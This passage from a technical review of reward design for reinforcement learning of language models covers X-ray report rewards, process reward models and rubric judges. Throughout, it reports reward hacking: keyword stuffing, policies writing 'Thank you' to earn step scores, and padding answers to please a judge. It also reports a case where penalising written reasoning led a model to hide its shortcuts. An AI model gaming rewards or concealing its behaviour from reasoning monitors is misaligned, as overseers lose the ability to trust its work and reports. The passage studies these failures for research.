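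In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning with the RadCliQ reward to train a general Qwen3-VL model that had no SFT on X-rays. Whether it beat RadVLM after SFT alone, on more than a million X-ray examples, depended on the metric. Its RadCliQ improved from 1.67 to 1.05, compared with 1.14 for RadVLM, and its RadGraph F1, which is a component of the reward, rose from 10.8 to 22.5, compared with 19.0. But it did worse than RadVLM on GREEN, which was not part of the reward (25.8, compared with 29.1), and on CheXbert macro F1 (22.3, compared with 30.5).

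### Strings of keywords, and a reward that counts word sequences

Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, considered three rewards for a seven-billion-parameter model and had problems with both clinical ones. The first was CheXpert F1, which uses the same 14 categories as CheXbert. When they sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation prompts, this score varied widely among reports for the same prompt. Training on it consistently collapsed early.

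The score varies widely because most reports have only a few positive labels, and changing one label can change the score a lot. In the four-finding example, losing the effusion label lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.67, and losing the opacity label as well lowers it to 0.

RadGraph F1 was steadier but encouraged what Guo and colleagues call "grammatically incoherent entity stuffing". The extraction program identifies clinical terms and the links between them, so a string of common medical keywords can score higher than a readable and more useful report. Training on RadGraph F1 raised that metric, but the model did distinctly worse on the other metrics than a model trained on BLEU-4. This may be the same failure as RadVLM's very short reports, because dropping connecting words shortens a report without removing entities.

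They chose BLEU-4 instead. It computes the share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Reordering whole sentences affects only the sequences that cross a sentence boundary, so BLEU-4 tolerates reordering fairly well. The four candidate reports score as follows, ignoring punctuation and capital letters:

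| Candidate | BLEU-4 | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A: same sentences, reordered | 0.86 | +0.80 |
| B: omits the effusion | 0.67 | +0.11 |
| C: denies the effusion | 0.85 | +0.75 |
| D: one finding, four times | 0.16 | −1.67 |

BLEU-4 would reinforce the false denial almost as strongly as the perfect report. Yet training on it raised both clinical metrics, CheXpert F1 from 0.474 after SFT to 0.506 and RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246, along with BLEU-4 itself, from 0.118 to 0.143. A model that can already recognise an effusion may get closer to the reference's wording by describing it correctly, so a crude reward can still favour accurate reports on average.

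Some of the improvement came from adjusting the KL penalty for each output, as Guo and colleagues did. With a constant penalty, CheXpert F1 reached only 0.484. Without any penalty, the reward still rose (BLEU-4 reached 0.132), but diagnostic accuracy fell (CheXpert F1 dropped to 0.463, below its level after SFT). RadGraph F1 is not a fully independent check, because it contributed to the validation score used to choose the checkpoint.

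### A composite of clinical metrics

In *EditGRPO*, Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) rewarded a three-billion-parameter model with the sum of three clinical metrics: RadGraph F1, CheXbert micro F1 and RaTEScore, which compares medical entities using embeddings. They chose micro F1 over macro F1 because macro F1 gives too sparse a signal on most datasets.

GRPO on this reward failed without SFT. Normal studies far outnumber abnormal ones, so a policy can earn a decent reward by reporting no abnormality for every patient. The model often wrote generic "no finding" statements, its advantages stayed flat, and it soon stopped improving.

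To fix this, they corrected some of the outputs during training. A program compares half of the outputs in the group with the reference report, sentence by sentence, and adds an edited copy of each of these to the group. It replaces sentences that contradict the reference, replaces or deletes unsupported ones, and adds missing ones. In candidate C, for example, it would replace the denial of the effusion with the reference's sentence.

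Pairing each output with its corrected copy also helps with a problem in GRPO, which gives every token in an output the same advantage. If C gets a negative advantage and its corrected copy a positive one, the effects on the sentences they share largely cancel out, so most of the update falls on the sentence that differs.

The next table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR. The SFT baseline trained for three epochs (passes through the data), while the runs that combine SFT with reinforcement learning switched to reinforcement learning after two. Dr. GRPO is the GRPO variant that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, and EditGRPO builds on it.

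| Training | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 | RaTEScore | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.543 | 0.358 |
| GRPO only | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.407 | 0.268 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.541 | 0.350 |
| SFT, then Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.546 | 0.363 |
| SFT, then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.383 |

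With the same composite reward, Dr. GRPO gave better results than continued SFT, while ordinary GRPO gave worse results, so the outcome depended on the algorithm as well as the reward. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and Dr. GRPO does not. This division may be especially harmful when the reward adds up several noisy scores.

A sum also lets the policy give up one component to gain on another. EditGRPO scored lower than SFT on RadGraph F1, even though RadGraph F1 was part of its reward, but higher on CheXbert and RaTEScore. On ReXGradient, RadGraph F1 fell further, from 0.329 to 0.299. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the metric's sensitivity to exact wording, which SFT teaches. That is plausible, but RadGraph F1 also covers details such as location, so some of the drop could reflect less accurate clinical content.

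The models trained with reinforcement learning on MIMIC-CXR kept their advantage over SFT on PadChest-GR, a Spanish dataset, where the average score across all metrics was 0.174 after SFT, 0.193 after Dr. GRPO and 0.260 after EditGRPO. This makes it less likely that the gains came only from learning the habits of one hospital's reports.

### Single rewards, composite rewards and independent tests

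A reward seems to resist hacking if it responds to every word, whether or not it combines several metrics. BERTScore, GLEU and BLEU-4 each worked as single rewards, and a string of keywords scores badly on them because they respond to the whole text. The single rewards that failed, RadGraph F1 and CheXpert F1, ignore most of the text. RadCliQ includes BERTScore and BLEU, which may be why it succeeded where RadGraph F1 alone did not. Testing this would require removing the terms from RadCliQ one at a time, but Gundersen and colleagues compared only the full composite with single metrics.

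GREEN is the most useful independent check because none of these experiments used it as a reward. GREEN scores improved with RadCliQ, BERTScore and GLEU as rewards, and they showed the damage from using RadGraph F1. But GREEN can score poor reports too highly. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained without SFT often wrote generic normal reports, yet it scored 0.268 in their tests, higher than CheXagent (0.236) and MedGemma (0.225), two models built for medical images.

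CheXbert F1 scores are hard to compare between papers. After SFT on ReXGradient, Gulluk and colleagues report macro scores of 0.67 to 0.71, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.197. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two groups probably calculate the metric differently. Gulluk and colleagues' version also distinguishes poorly between models. In the selection experiments, GPT-4o mini, a general commercial model given no examples in its prompt, scored 0.695 on it, about the same as Qwen3-VL-4B after SFT (0.689). Yet GPT-4o mini's RadGraph F1 was only a third as high. A rise of 0.03 on this version of CheXbert F1, like the one from Chamfer training, is therefore difficult to interpret.

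A panel of radiologists comparing reports from before and after training, without knowing which was which, would provide much stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues thank a radiologist for help with evaluation, but their comparison of rewards relies on automatic metrics. Zhang and colleagues write that the metrics may not fully match expert radiologists' judgments and that human evaluation is still necessary. In Prabhu and colleagues' tests, even GREEN scores matched doctors' error counts only loosely.

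## When is it better to reward each step, and can steps be scored without a fixed order?

In the X-ray experiments, the reward was a single number for the whole report, so GRPO reinforced any false sentences in a good report along with the true ones. A step-level reward, also called a process reward, scores each part of the output separately. Researchers developed these rewards mainly for mathematics, where a solution is a chain of steps and one mistake can invalidate every step after it.

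Step-level rewards also address a weakness of rewards that check only the final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such a check gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning. Step scores are most useful for long solutions that seldom reach the right answer, provided that each step can be judged reliably.

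### Where step scores come from

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of machine-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained a version of GPT-4 to predict these labels. This kind of model is called a process reward model, while an outcome reward model predicts only whether the whole solution is right.

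For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. Step labels and outcome labels carry the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where a wrong solution first went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model to choose among finished solutions, not for reinforcement learning. When it chose from 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

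Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimated them. To label a step, a second model finishes the solution from that point N times (eight in their experiments):

soft label = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / N

hard label = 1 if any continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise

Math-Shepherd trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used it as the reward in PPO. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, which contains school-level problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. With an outcome reward model instead, Mistral-7B reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

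These labels measure whether a solution can still be rescued, not whether the step is correct. If the second model recovers from a mistake 30% of the time, then 94% of the time at least one of eight continuations will succeed and the mistaken step will get a hard label of 1. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that labels from continuations were noisier than labels from people or a judge model. The researchers kept only the solutions on which the continuations and a judge agreed about where the mistake was. This left about 40% of 860,000 samples, and a model trained on them was much better at locating errors.

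Continuations also take a lot of compute. Sampling eight from each step of a ten-step solution requires 80 extra generations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method that uses less compute by repeatedly halving the solution to find the first mistake. This would take about four checks instead of ten.

### Sum, product or minimum

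Suppose that a process reward model gives each correct step 0.9 and each wrong step 0.1. The step scores can be combined in several ways:

| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct steps | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| The same three, plus five that restate them | 7.2 | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| Eight steps, one of them wrong | 6.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The sum of the step scores rises with every extra step, so it ranks the long wrong solution far above the short correct one. The product penalises length, but the minimum does not. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which estimates the probability that every step is correct, though the minimum did almost as well (77.6%).

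Reinforcement learning normally values each step by adding up the rewards for that step and all later ones, often with a discount for distant steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training, a nine-step answer in which the first three steps planned the solution and the other six carried it out and made mistakes. The planning steps got values of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps got negative values, even the correct ones. Training on such values teaches a model to plan without ever carrying out the solution.

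Their runs with the sum collapsed after 25 training steps. By step 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its value, and later steps get 0. In practice, they reweight the rewards and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged:

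r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight is on the lowest reward, so the new rewards add up to approximately that reward. In the nine-step example, all the values became negative, with the lowest at the first wrong step.

Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and raised the average score to 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a reward that checked only the final answer. It reached the same accuracy on one of the tests in about 30% as many training steps. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one test, AMC23, where the score was 82.5, compared with 60.0 for answer checking alone. The advantage over answer checking was smaller for the other two models, at 3.8 and 2.7 points.

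Taking the minimum only delayed reward hacking. When step scores were the sole reward, the share of correct answers fell sharply around training step 270 while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether anything follows it, and "Thank you" contains no mathematical error to penalise. Reward hacking occurred in every run that relied on step scores alone. Cheng and colleagues found that the answer checks helped prevent it.

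### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without them

DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the developers' reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness. The developers also wrote that a learned step judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining takes a lot of compute and complicates the training process. The hacking that Cheng and colleagues saw supports this decision, although their mixed runs suggest that a few checked answers can make step scores usable.

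Process rewards are still in use in 2026, often alongside some other check. *ConsensusBench* (2026), for example, adds them to the reward for the final answer. They also help to choose among finished solutions, but *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) found that they help less on the hardest problems, where they can favour reasoning that is locally correct but wrong overall. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found little or no benefit in using a separate process reward model to select answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

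Some researchers are making step scores more dependable by basing them on computer checks. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains its step judge on labels grounded in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a formal specification. Neither approach transfers easily to an X-ray report, because a proof checker cannot compare the report's findings with the image.

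### Do findings need an order?

There is a reasonable case against step-level rewards for reports and lists, because independent findings don't form a chain. *Math-Shepherd* scores a step by what can follow it, but a policy that has just falsely written "There is no left pleural effusion" can still report the other three findings just as well. The continuations therefore add mostly noise to a direct check of the sentence. Using the minimum step score is also harder to justify for a report than for a proof, which one wrong step can invalidate, because a report with one false finding may still contain three useful ones.

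Labels are another problem, because PRM800K covers only mathematics and judging steps is more subjective elsewhere. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trained a process reward model for answering questions with a search engine, checked its automatic labels against those of another model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added useful information. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of models that write software tests, people corrected 46 of 450 automatic step labels.

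Checking every step can also take a lot of compute. With eight continuations per sentence, a GRPO group of eight ten-sentence reports would need 640 continuations. A trained process reward model avoids generating these during reinforcement learning because it can score every step in one pass, but someone must first produce its training labels.

Findings can still be scored one at a time, because these objections apply only to particular ways of making step scores. Report datasets include reference reports, which list the correct findings. A program can match each sentence to a reference finding and score the pair directly, without continuations, step labels or any assumption about order. In candidate C, the three true sentences would score well and the denial of the effusion would score badly, as long as the similarity measure can detect a denial. GRPO could then compare that sentence with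 the statements about the effusion in the group's other reports. *EditGRPO* pursued the same aim by adding corrected copies of reports to the group.

Scoring each sentence separately can't penalise omissions, however. Candidate B omits the effusion, but each of its three sentences is true and would get full marks. The reward therefore still needs a term for the whole report, such as recall.

A judge model that reads the whole report could itself make a finding's score depend on where it appears. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes judges that write out their reasoning before scoring each step. Once such a judge has marked one step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong too. This bias may do little harm in a proof, but in a list it would penalise correct findings that come after a false one.

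### Matching reasoning steps by content

*H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy and colleagues, 2026) scored steps without requiring a fixed order. The researchers trained models to answer questions about where objects are in an image. Before answering, the model breaks the question into steps, each with a sub-question, a sub-answer and, where relevant, a box around the part of the image that supports the sub-answer. For instance, to decide whether an oven is to the right of a bowl, the model can locate either object first.

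The reward takes four calculations:

1. Compute the similarity of every output step to every reference step. This is the average of the cosine similarity of the sub-questions, the cosine similarity of the sub-answers and the overlap of the boxes. If the reference step has no box, the average covers only the text.
2. Pair the steps one to one with Hungarian matching.
3. Add up the similarities of the pairs and divide by the number of steps in the longer list. Call the result S.
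4. Compute the reward:

R = 0.1 × format + answer × max(0, S − 0.5)

The answer term is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward multiplies the two terms, so plausible steps that lead to a wrong answer get no reward. This blocks the kind of hacking Cheng and colleagues saw, in which empty text got high step scores.

The multiplication also has drawbacks. If all eight outputs in a group are wrong but well formatted, they all get 0.1 and the policy learns nothing, just as with exact match. A correct answer can also get only 0.1. If the reference has four steps and the model reaches the right answer in two, both of which match perfectly, S is 2/4, or 0.5, and the reward is the same as for a wrong answer. The order of the steps doesn't affect the reward, but to score well, an output must still divide the solution into roughly the same steps as the reference.

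Peh and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 10,000 synthetic examples and then applied GRPO in groups of eight. One comparison model paired steps by position, first with first and second with second. A two-stage version, H-GRPO+, trained with fixed order and then with Hungarian matching. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers on three test sets, in per cent, and the average overlap of the boxes on two of them:

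| Training | RoboSpatial | CV-Bench | EmbSpatial | Box overlap, CV-Bench | Box overlap, EmbSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 64.43 | 66.83 | 47.14 | 0.257 | 0.262 |
| GRPO on answer and format | 69.38 | 68.95 | 49.04 | 0.264 | 0.275 |
| Steps in fixed order | 70.28 | 69.37 | 50.85 | 0.274 | 0.301 |
| Hungarian matching | 70.81 | 69.33 | 51.51 | 0.281 | 0.308 |
| Hungarian matching, boxes not scored | 72.23 | 69.22 | 49.04 | 0.265 | 0.278 |
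| Fixed order, then Hungarian (H-GRPO+) | 67.82 | 69.79 | 52.34 | 0.290 | 0.318 |

Rewarding the steps helped somewhat, but ignoring their order made little difference. Hungarian matching, which ignores order, changed accuracy by +0.53, −0.04 and +0.66 points compared with fixed order. The paper lists a single random seed, so differences this small could be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the fixed-order score, as defined in the paper, divides by the number of reference steps instead of the length of the longer sequence, which removes the direct penalty for extra steps.

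Fine-tuning may explain why order mattered so little. Before GRPO began, the model had learned to imitate the 10,000 synthetic examples, which all came from the same prompt. If it already wrote its steps in the usual order, both methods would mostly have paired the same steps. Hungarian matching should matter more when the references come from many writers, as X-ray reports do.

The two-stage version had the best accuracy on two test sets but scored 2.46 points lower than fixed order on RoboSpatial. With a second model, Gemma-4-E2B, the two-stage version again scored lower on RoboSpatial (by 0.86 points) and higher on the other two sets (by 0.45 and 0.83 points). This makes the pattern a little more credible, though if each stage ran for the full 2,500 steps, the two-stage model also had twice as much training.

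Better steps did not always lead to better answers. On RoboSpatial, the model trained without a reward for boxes was the most accurate, and answers were no more likely to be correct for images with better boxes. Peh and colleagues also hid the regions that H-GRPO+ had boxed and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell by 11 to 20 points, which they take as evidence that the model relies on those regions. However, hiding the relevant objects would make the task harder for any model that looks at the image. Hiding equally large regions elsewhere would be a useful comparison.

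H-GRPO scores steps individually, but it then combines the scores into one reward, so every token still gets the same advantage.

### A separate advantage for each step

*SAPO* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each step its own advantage, but its steps come in a fixed order. The model predicts which product a customer will buy next. Each product has a code of three tokens, from broad category to fine detail. The model writes three passages of reasoning, one for each token, and then the three tokens. SAPO treats each passage and its token as one step.

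The step's reward is a constant α if the token is correct and 0 otherwise, and there is a small bonus for correct format at the last token. GRPO then compares the first steps of all the outputs, then the second steps, and so on. If every output names the wrong product but some get the broad category right, the first step still provides a learning signal. Zheng and colleagues also divide each step's advantage by its length so that long steps don't dominate the update.

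They prove that rewarding partial matches needn't change the best policy. Let K be the number of tokens in a code, and compare two objectives:

J_out = the probability that all K tokens are correct

J_match = α × (the sum, over the K positions, of the probability that the token there is correct)

The proposition states that if some available policy always produces the correct code, then J_out and J_match have the same best policies. J_out can't exceed 1, and J_match can't exceed Kα. Each reaches its bound only if every token is correct on every prompt, and by assumption some policy achieves this.

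The assumption requires one correct product per prompt, a unique code for every product and a policy that is never wrong. But two customers with the same history can buy different things. Even after SAPO training, the right product was among the model's top ten suggestions for at most 16% of test customers.

Without a perfect policy, the two objectives can rank predictions differently. Suppose that codes have two tokens and that customers with a certain history buy product (a, x) 40% of the time, (b, y) 30% and (b, z) 30%. Predicting (a, x) is right most often and gets an average of 0.8 tokens correct. Predicting (b, y) gets an average of 0.9 tokens correct, because b is the right first token 60% of the time. J_out is therefore higher for (a, x), while J_match is higher for (b, y). Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that J_match then adds up separate probabilities, and they call it an "aligned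 refinement" of exact match. The proposition also leaves out the format bonus and doesn't cover whether training will find the best policy.

The same argument applies to set-based rewards. If only fully correct reports get the maximum score and a perfect policy is available, maximising the reward leads to fully correct reports in any order. But this doesn't guarantee anything about imperfect reports. A reward that gives only fully correct reports the maximum score can still score a false denial above an omission.

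Zheng and colleagues tested the parts of SAPO separately on three categories of Amazon products. The scores are NDCG@10, which is higher when the correct product appears nearer the top of ten suggestions:

| Training | Office products | Video games | Industrial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.1020 | 0.0466 | 0.0899 |
| GRPO with exact match | 0.1083 | 0.0256 | 0.0903 |
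| SAPO without step rewards | 0.1115 | 0.0498 | 0.0990 |
| SAPO without separate advantages | 0.1093 | 0.0528 | 0.0990 |
| Full SAPO | 0.1245 | 0.0529 | 0.1012 |

The version without step rewards gives every step the same exact-match reward, so it differs from ordinary GRPO mainly in adjusting for the length of each step. That adjustment seems to account for most of the improvement over GRPO on video games and industrial products. Separate advantages gave a clear benefit only on office products.

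SAPO can't score a report by position, because the third sentence may describe the heart in one output and the lungs in another. H-GRPO's matching could identify which sentences to compare, and SAPO's advantages could then credit each one separately. Neither paper tests this combination.

### What happens when training penalises written reasoning?

Scoring a report's sentences affects the text its readers receive. Developers read the reasoning a model writes before its answer to find out how it reached that answer, but training on this reasoning can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

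Google described such a case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

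## Do checklists marked by a judge model solve the problem?

Word overlap and sentence embeddings both scored a report too highly when it denied a finding. A language model can usually distinguish a finding from its denial, so many developers now use one as a judge. They write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge decides which criteria the output meets. Each criterion covers whether a point is present, not where it appears, so a rubric also treats good content as an unordered set.

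Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward like this:

R = [ Σ_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + Σ_{w_k < 0} |w_k| (1 − g_k) ] / Σ_k |w_k|

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge decides the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Criteria with positive weights describe what the output should contain, while those with negative weights describe faults, whose weight the output receives by avoiding them.

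This is an invented rubric for the X-ray with four findings, applied to the four candidate reports by a judge that makes no mistakes:

| Criterion | Weight | A: reordered | B: omits the effusion | C: denies the effusion | D: one finding, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a left pleural effusion | 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| Reports an opacity in the right lower lobe | 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
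| Says that the heart size is normal | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Says that there is no pneumothorax | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Says that there is no pleural effusion | −6 | no | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

B meets positive criteria worth 9 points and avoids the fault worth 6, so it scores 15/20. In a GRPO group, the four advantages would be +1.44, +0.41, −0.83 and −1.03. Training would make the false denial less likely, whereas word F1, BLEU-4 and Chamfer distance all reinforced it.

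B and C get different scores only because of the negative criterion. Without it, both would score 9/14, or 0.64. The rubric doesn't penalise an invented fracture, so a report that contains one along with all four findings still scores 1.00. A rubric with only positive criteria measures a weighted form of recall, so adding text never lowers the score.

### Where the criteria come from

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Writing criteria this way is too expensive for most training sets, so in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the rubrics from reference answers. The rubrics covered about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt.

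One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severely acidic blood. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first. The rubric's one pitfall has a weight of −1.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in groups of 16, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and a program added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall. Compared with marks from a judge that saw neither a rubric nor a reference, it improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by 7%.

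Much of that advantage may come from the reference answers. In a separate experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had in training, besides the prompt and the output | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
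| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference answer, without a rubric, produced about two thirds of the total gain. A rubric written without the reference did no better.

GPT-4o mini also marked the main HealthBench test, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would have scored well there too. The multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, and the gain on them was much smaller.

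The HealthBench score was 37.2% both with and without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes the policy will make.

### Checklists and learned reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find such mistakes. Several small models of different sizes answer an instruction, and a larger model lists the ways those answers could fail. Each item becomes a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. The larger model marks each item 25 times, and the program averages the marks. If code can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains three commas, that check counts for half of the item's score.

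The researchers used these scores to choose the better of two answers to each prompt, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The results therefore show that checklists can rank fixed pairs of answers. They don't show how well checklists work as a reward in GRPO, where the outputs change as the model trains.

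The table shows three of the five benchmarks. FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of another model. All scores are percentages.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 28.8 |
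| Skywork, a learned reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 36.2 |

Checklist feedback was the only kind that improved scores on all five benchmarks. On three of them, training with the same judge but no checklist gave worse results than no training at all, so the checklist must have helped. But training with Skywork, a reward model, gave much better results on AlpacaEval, so whether checklists are better than reward models depends on the benchmark.

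In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. To counter this, the researchers added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information. Marking the 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end processors.

### Two cheaper scores that use a reference

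PrefBERT, the scorer that Li and colleagues built for GRPO, has only 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the output together and predicts a quality rating between 0 and 1. They trained it on 19,000 examples of answers rated from 1 to 5.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PrefBERT and three other rewards, one at a time. GPT-4 rated the results on the whole test set, and four of the researchers rated the answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how many answers got at least 4 out of 5:

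| Reward | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| Learned reward model, 3 billion parameters | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the model trained with the large reward model highest, but human raters put it below the untrained model. Its answers had reached the maximum length by step 60 of training, and the human raters found them wordy. A judge model may therefore fail to detect that a policy has learned to pad its answers. The model trained with PrefBERT did well with both GPT-4 and the human raters, though those raters were PrefBERT's developers.

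Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, avoid using a model to score outputs during training. Before training, a language model identifies the key points of each reference answer and picks out short keywords for each point, about 15% of the text in total. It also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. The reward, called RLVRR, is the average of a content score and a style score. The content score is

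content = average over key points of [ length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword sequence ]

As in ROUGE-L, the shared sequence may have gaps but must keep its order. Suppose the keywords for a point are "bicarbonate", "780" and "150", in that order. An output that mentions "780" before "bicarbonate" and then "150" has two keywords in the right order, so it scores 2/3. An output that gives all three in order twice scores 3/6, because its sequence is six keywords long. The key points themselves can come in any order.

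These are the averages over five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, for base models with three and seven billion parameters:

| Training | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT on 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with a rubric and GPT-4o mini as the judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
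| GRPO with RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

All the GRPO runs used 10,000 examples. RLVRR added 0.7% to the time per training step, compared with 6% for the rubric judge.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the content score with the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the output, the smaller model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content score. The policy had learned to write extremely long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible.

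The paper attributes this to both the loss of order and the incentive to write more. The simpler score ignores order and also no longer divides by the length of the longer sequence, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The incentive to write more seems the more likely cause, because the simpler score is plain recall, which doesn't penalise extra text. Dividing an unordered keyword count by the longer length would show whether order matters, but the paper does not include that test.

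*From General Reward to Targeted Reward* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses specific questions instead of keywords to check whether a long text is complete and accurate. It reports a 20% improvement for widely used open models.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when GRPO optimises heavily for a rubric reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge and one with a strong judge, and kept everything else the same.

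The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same outputs against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On medical prompts, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%. In science, the figures were 75.8% and 92.1%.

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy still improved by the panel's standard, but much less than it did by the training reward.

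To measure how much of the new credit was undeserved, they compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

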